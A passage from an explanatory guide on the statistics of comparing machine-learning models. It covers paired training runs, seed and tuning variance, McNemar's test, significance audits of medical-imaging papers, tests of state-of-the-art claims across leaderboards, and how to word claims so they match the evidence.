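Bouthillier and colleagues propose comparing two methods by training both repeatedly, pairing the runs, and calculating the share of pairs in which the new method scores higher. Two equal methods would each win half the pairs. The proposed threshold for a meaningful improvement is 75%, which corresponds to a gain of about one standard deviation if both methods' scores are normally distributed with the same spread.

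The share of pairs the new method wins is uncertain, so they compute a confidence interval for it by resampling the pairs. They accept the new method if the lower end of the interval is above 50% and the upper end is above 75%. They recommend at least 29 pairs, enough to miss a true 75% win rate only 5% of the time. A method can pass with an observed share below 75%. For example, 20 wins in 29 pairs (69%) gives an interval from 52% to 86%. An author who wants to claim that a method wins at least three times in four should also require the observed share to reach 75%, which takes 22 wins in 29 pairs.

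In simulations with 50 runs per method, the rule declared a false winner in about 5% of cases and missed about 30% of meaningful improvements. Comparing single runs, and accepting only gains at least as large as a typical published one, produced a false winner in about 10% of cases and missed about 75% of meaningful improvements.

Pairing means giving both methods the same data split and, where possible, the same random choices in each repeat. If a split is hard for both methods, both scores fall and the gap between them changes little. When the paired scores have a correlation of 0.8, the gap's variance is a fifth of what it would be without pairing, so a fifth as many runs give the same precision.

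Repeating the hyperparameter search for every run is usually too expensive, so most groups tune once and reuse the settings. All their runs then share the luck of that one search. If $\rho$ is the correlation this causes between runs, the variance of the mean of $k$ runs is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\,\sigma^2.$$

The first term shrinks with more runs, but the second approaches $\rho\sigma^2$. With $\rho = 0.5$, even a thousand runs estimate the mean no more precisely than two independent ones. Bouthillier and colleagues saw this limit when they changed only the starting weights. Even on the task where that worked best, no number of runs gave a more precise estimate than about two complete repeats. When they changed the data split, data order and everything else except the tuning, the runs were as precise as 2 to 100 complete repeats, depending on the task. A hundred such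 runs took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours for a hundred complete repeats.

Many research teams cannot run this many seeds. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, would have taken about 11 seeds per recipe, and an effect of 3.2 points about 40. The number of seeds grows with the square of $\sigma$, so reducing the variation between runs can help more than a larger budget. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models by reinforcement learning, storing the weights in a compact 4-bit format cut the standard deviation to about a third and the required seeds from 56 to about 7. The guide calls a gain of 2 points from one seed "a hope", in contrast to a gain of 5 points over 16 seeds with an interval that excludes zero.

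Fixing the random seed lets others reproduce the same number, but the conclusion may hold only for that seed, as Bouthillier, Laurent and Vincent (2019) point out in *Unreproducible Research is Reproducible*. They trained image classifiers with ten seeds each. The classifiers' ranking varied greatly between seeds on MNIST but was fairly stable on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset of photographs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) found a similar problem when it compared variants of sparse autoencoders, a type of interpretability tool, using three training seeds. On nine metrics each seed produced a different winner, and on 16 others only two of the three seeds produced the same winner.

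### Comparing predictions example by example

Two finished models can also be compared in pairs, using their answers to the same test examples. The standard method for right-or-wrong answers is McNemar's test. It ignores the examples on which both models are right or both are wrong. Of the rest, let $b$ be the number that only the new model gets right and $c$ the number that only the baseline gets right. If the models are equally good, each of these examples is a coin flip, and

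$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

Suppose a baseline gets 800 of 1,000 examples right and a new model gets 820.

| | Only new model right ($b$) | Only baseline right ($c$) | Statistic | Exceeds 3.84 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models that mostly agree | 30 | 10 | 10.0 | yes |
| Models that often disagree | 120 | 100 | 1.8 | no |

In both rows, the models score 82% and 80%. The 20 extra correct answers are strong evidence when the models disagree on 40 examples and weak evidence when they disagree on 220. A copied score gives only the 80%, so readers can't tell which row applies. Authors can let later researchers count the disagreements by publishing their model's answer to each example.

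If both groups used the same test examples, a large enough lead can be shown to pass McNemar's test even without the baseline's individual answers. The worst case is that the two models share as few right answers as their scores allow. If the baseline gets 800 of 1,000 examples right, a lead of 38 examples passes even in that case, while a smaller lead may or may not pass. The test accounts only for chance in the test sample. It compares two finished models, so a significant result doesn't show whether retraining would reverse the lead.

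On a small test set, even a gain with no losses may not exceed chance. With 50 positives, a new model that finds all 40 that the baseline found and four more raises recall from 0.80 to 0.88. The formula above is an approximation that is too lenient when the models disagree on so few examples, so it is better to calculate the coin-flip probability exactly. If the models were equally good, a split as lopsided as 4 to 0 would occur 12.5% of the time. The new model would need six extra positives and no losses, for a recall of 0.92, to bring that probability below 5%.

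*False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 347 papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading medical imaging conference. More than 80% claimed to outperform earlier methods, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers (those that outline structures in an image) tested for statistical significance. The median classification test set had 500 images and the median lead was 0.01, or five images. Even if a new model gained five correct answers and lost none, its lead would fall just short of significance at the usual 5% level, because when two equally good models disagree on five images, all five favour the same model 6.25% of the time.

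Christodoulou and colleagues also estimated the probability that each paper's best method was no better than its runner-up. It was above 5% in 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the segmentation papers, and above 30% in 58% and 25% respectively. The estimate depends on how often two models are right on the same images. Papers rarely report this, so Christodoulou and colleagues used typical values from other datasets. The conclusions held with higher or lower values, but the figures remain estimates. They calculate that a lead of 0.01 in accuracy would need a test set at least eight times as large, or about 4,000 images.

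### Leads that depend on a few datasets

Authors often average scores over several datasets and call the model with the best average the state of the art. In *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, Oh (2026) counted how many abstracts of papers accepted at six major AI conferences use that phrase. In 2025, 29% did, ranging from 20% at ACL, a language conference, to 41% at CVPR, a computer vision conference. Some of these abstracts may only mention the state of the art without claiming to have beaten it.

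Oh applied three tests to pairs of top models on ten public leaderboards to see how often the model with the better average also has the advantages readers would assume.

- The effect size is the mean gain over the datasets divided by the standard deviation of the gains. It has to exceed 0.2.
- The win rate is the share of datasets on which the model with the better average wins. It has to exceed 60%.
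- The breakdown point is the smallest share of datasets whose removal would reverse the ranking. It has to exceed 20%.

For example, a model might beat its rival by 12 points on one dataset and by 1 point on three others, and lose by 1 point on the remaining six. Its average is 0.9 points higher. The effect size is 0.22, which just passes, but the win rate is 40%, and removing the dataset with the 12-point gain reverses the ranking. A model that led by about 0.2 points on every dataset would have a smaller average gain but pass all three tests.

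The share of pairs that failed at least one test ranged from 39% on MMLU to 75% on a time-series benchmark scored by squared error, and was 52% across all 1,702 pairs. The ten leaderboards come from seven projects, because Oh counts three parts of one tabular benchmark and two metrics of the time-series benchmark separately. Failures were most common near the top of the leaderboards, where authors compete for first place. On MMLU, 53% of pairs among the ten best models failed, compared with 20% among the best 60.

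A pair counts as failing if it fails just one test, so it matters whether the thresholds are too strict. Oh argues that each threshold is lenient on its own, and that requiring wins on 60% of datasets is well below the 75% Bouthillier and colleagues ask for. If the required win rate is lowered to a bare majority, between 35% and 75% of pairs still fail, depending on the leaderboard, and the rate across all pairs drops to 49%. Oh writes that the rates stay above 50% on all ten leaderboards even with the most lenient single threshold, but the paper's table contradicts this for five of them. "About half" is therefore a better summary than "more than half".

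The breakdown test is the strictest of the three. If a model's gains follow a bell curve across datasets, removing the fifth of datasets with the largest gains lowers the mean gain by 0.35 standard deviations, so passing requires an effect size of 0.35. The win-rate test requires about 0.25. A model with an effect size of 0.3 over 100 datasets would fail the breakdown test even though its average gain is three standard errors above zero. The breakdown test produced the most failures on eight of the ten leaderboards.

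With few datasets, Oh's tests can instead be too lenient. On the speech recognition leaderboard, which has eight datasets, 54% of pairs passed all three tests. But the Wilcoxon test, a standard significance test that ranks the gains across datasets, found a significant difference in only 9% of pairs. Oh's tests describe how widely a gain is spread, so passing them is no substitute for a significance test, and failing them doesn't show that a gain is due to chance.

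More datasets wouldn't necessarily help either. On MMLU, 30% of pairs failed with seven subjects and 39% with all 57. Oh accepts that an average is often enough for choosing a model, but asks authors who have only an average to claim no more than a better average. The three tests need only the scores for each dataset, so readers can run them on most published tables without new experiments.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

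Qiu arranges claims about a model in five steps, each needing evidence the previous one did not. The examples below again use the invented birdsong model.

| Step | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | The model's answers score 88% on this test. | the answers and the scoring settings |
| Comparative | It scores higher than the earlier model. | a baseline under matched conditions, and a margin for chance |
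| Mechanistic | The echo layer caused the gain. | repeated training with and without the layer |
| Generalisation | The gain also holds in other regions. | independent tests on recordings from elsewhere |
| Problem progress | The model makes bird surveys more reliable. | a trial in real surveys |

A leaderboard normally supports at most the first two steps. According to Qiu, "state of the art" depends on the protocol, the resource budget and the date, so an author who uses the phrase should state all three. The later steps need not be taken in order. For example, a group can show that its system works in other regions without knowing which component makes it work.

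Reporting checklists help authors supply the evidence. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) lists 32 items that 19 researchers from several fields agreed on. They wrote the list for scientific studies that use machine learning as evidence, but suggest parts of it also suit papers about new methods. For a comparison, an author can answer the relevant items once for the new model and once for each baseline.

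| REFORMS items | What to report for every model in the table |
|---|---|
| 3a, 3e | data sources and dates, number of examples, number in each class |
| 4a to 4c | excluded examples and the reason, corrupt records, every preprocessing step |
| 5c to 5e | data splits, how the reported version was chosen, how the hyperparameters were tuned |
| 5f | why this baseline is an appropriate one |
| 7a to 7c | metrics, margins and how they were calculated, choice of statistical test and its assumptions |

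The list has no item on whether a baseline score is copied or rerun, so authors should label this themselves. Checklists may change behaviour. Kapoor and colleagues report that about half of the papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference in 2018 came with code and data, and that more than 75% did after the conference introduced a checklist in 2019, although other things may also have changed between those years.

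The wording can then follow from what the author was able to match. A claim about finished systems might read:

> On the same 2,000 test recordings, our model identified 88.0% of birds and the earlier model, run with its released weights, identified 82.0%. The gain is 6.0 points (95% interval 4.3 to 7.7, paired by recording). The models were trained on different recordings, so the gain does not show that our method is better.

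A claim about methods needs a matched design and repeated training:

> We trained both methods on the same 50,000 recordings with 100 tuning trials each. Over 29 paired runs with new data splits and seeds, our method averaged 88.0% accuracy and the earlier method averaged 86.0%. Ours scored higher in 24 runs (83%, 95% interval 69% to 97%). We tuned each method only once, so the interval doesn't account for how results would vary if we repeated the tuning.

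If the author can't run the baseline or match its protocol, the score can stay in the paper without a ranking:

> The earlier paper reports 91% after removing recordings shorter than five seconds. It does not list the removed recordings, and neither code nor weights are available. We copy the score for reference, but it is not comparable with our 88%, so we make no claim about which model is better.
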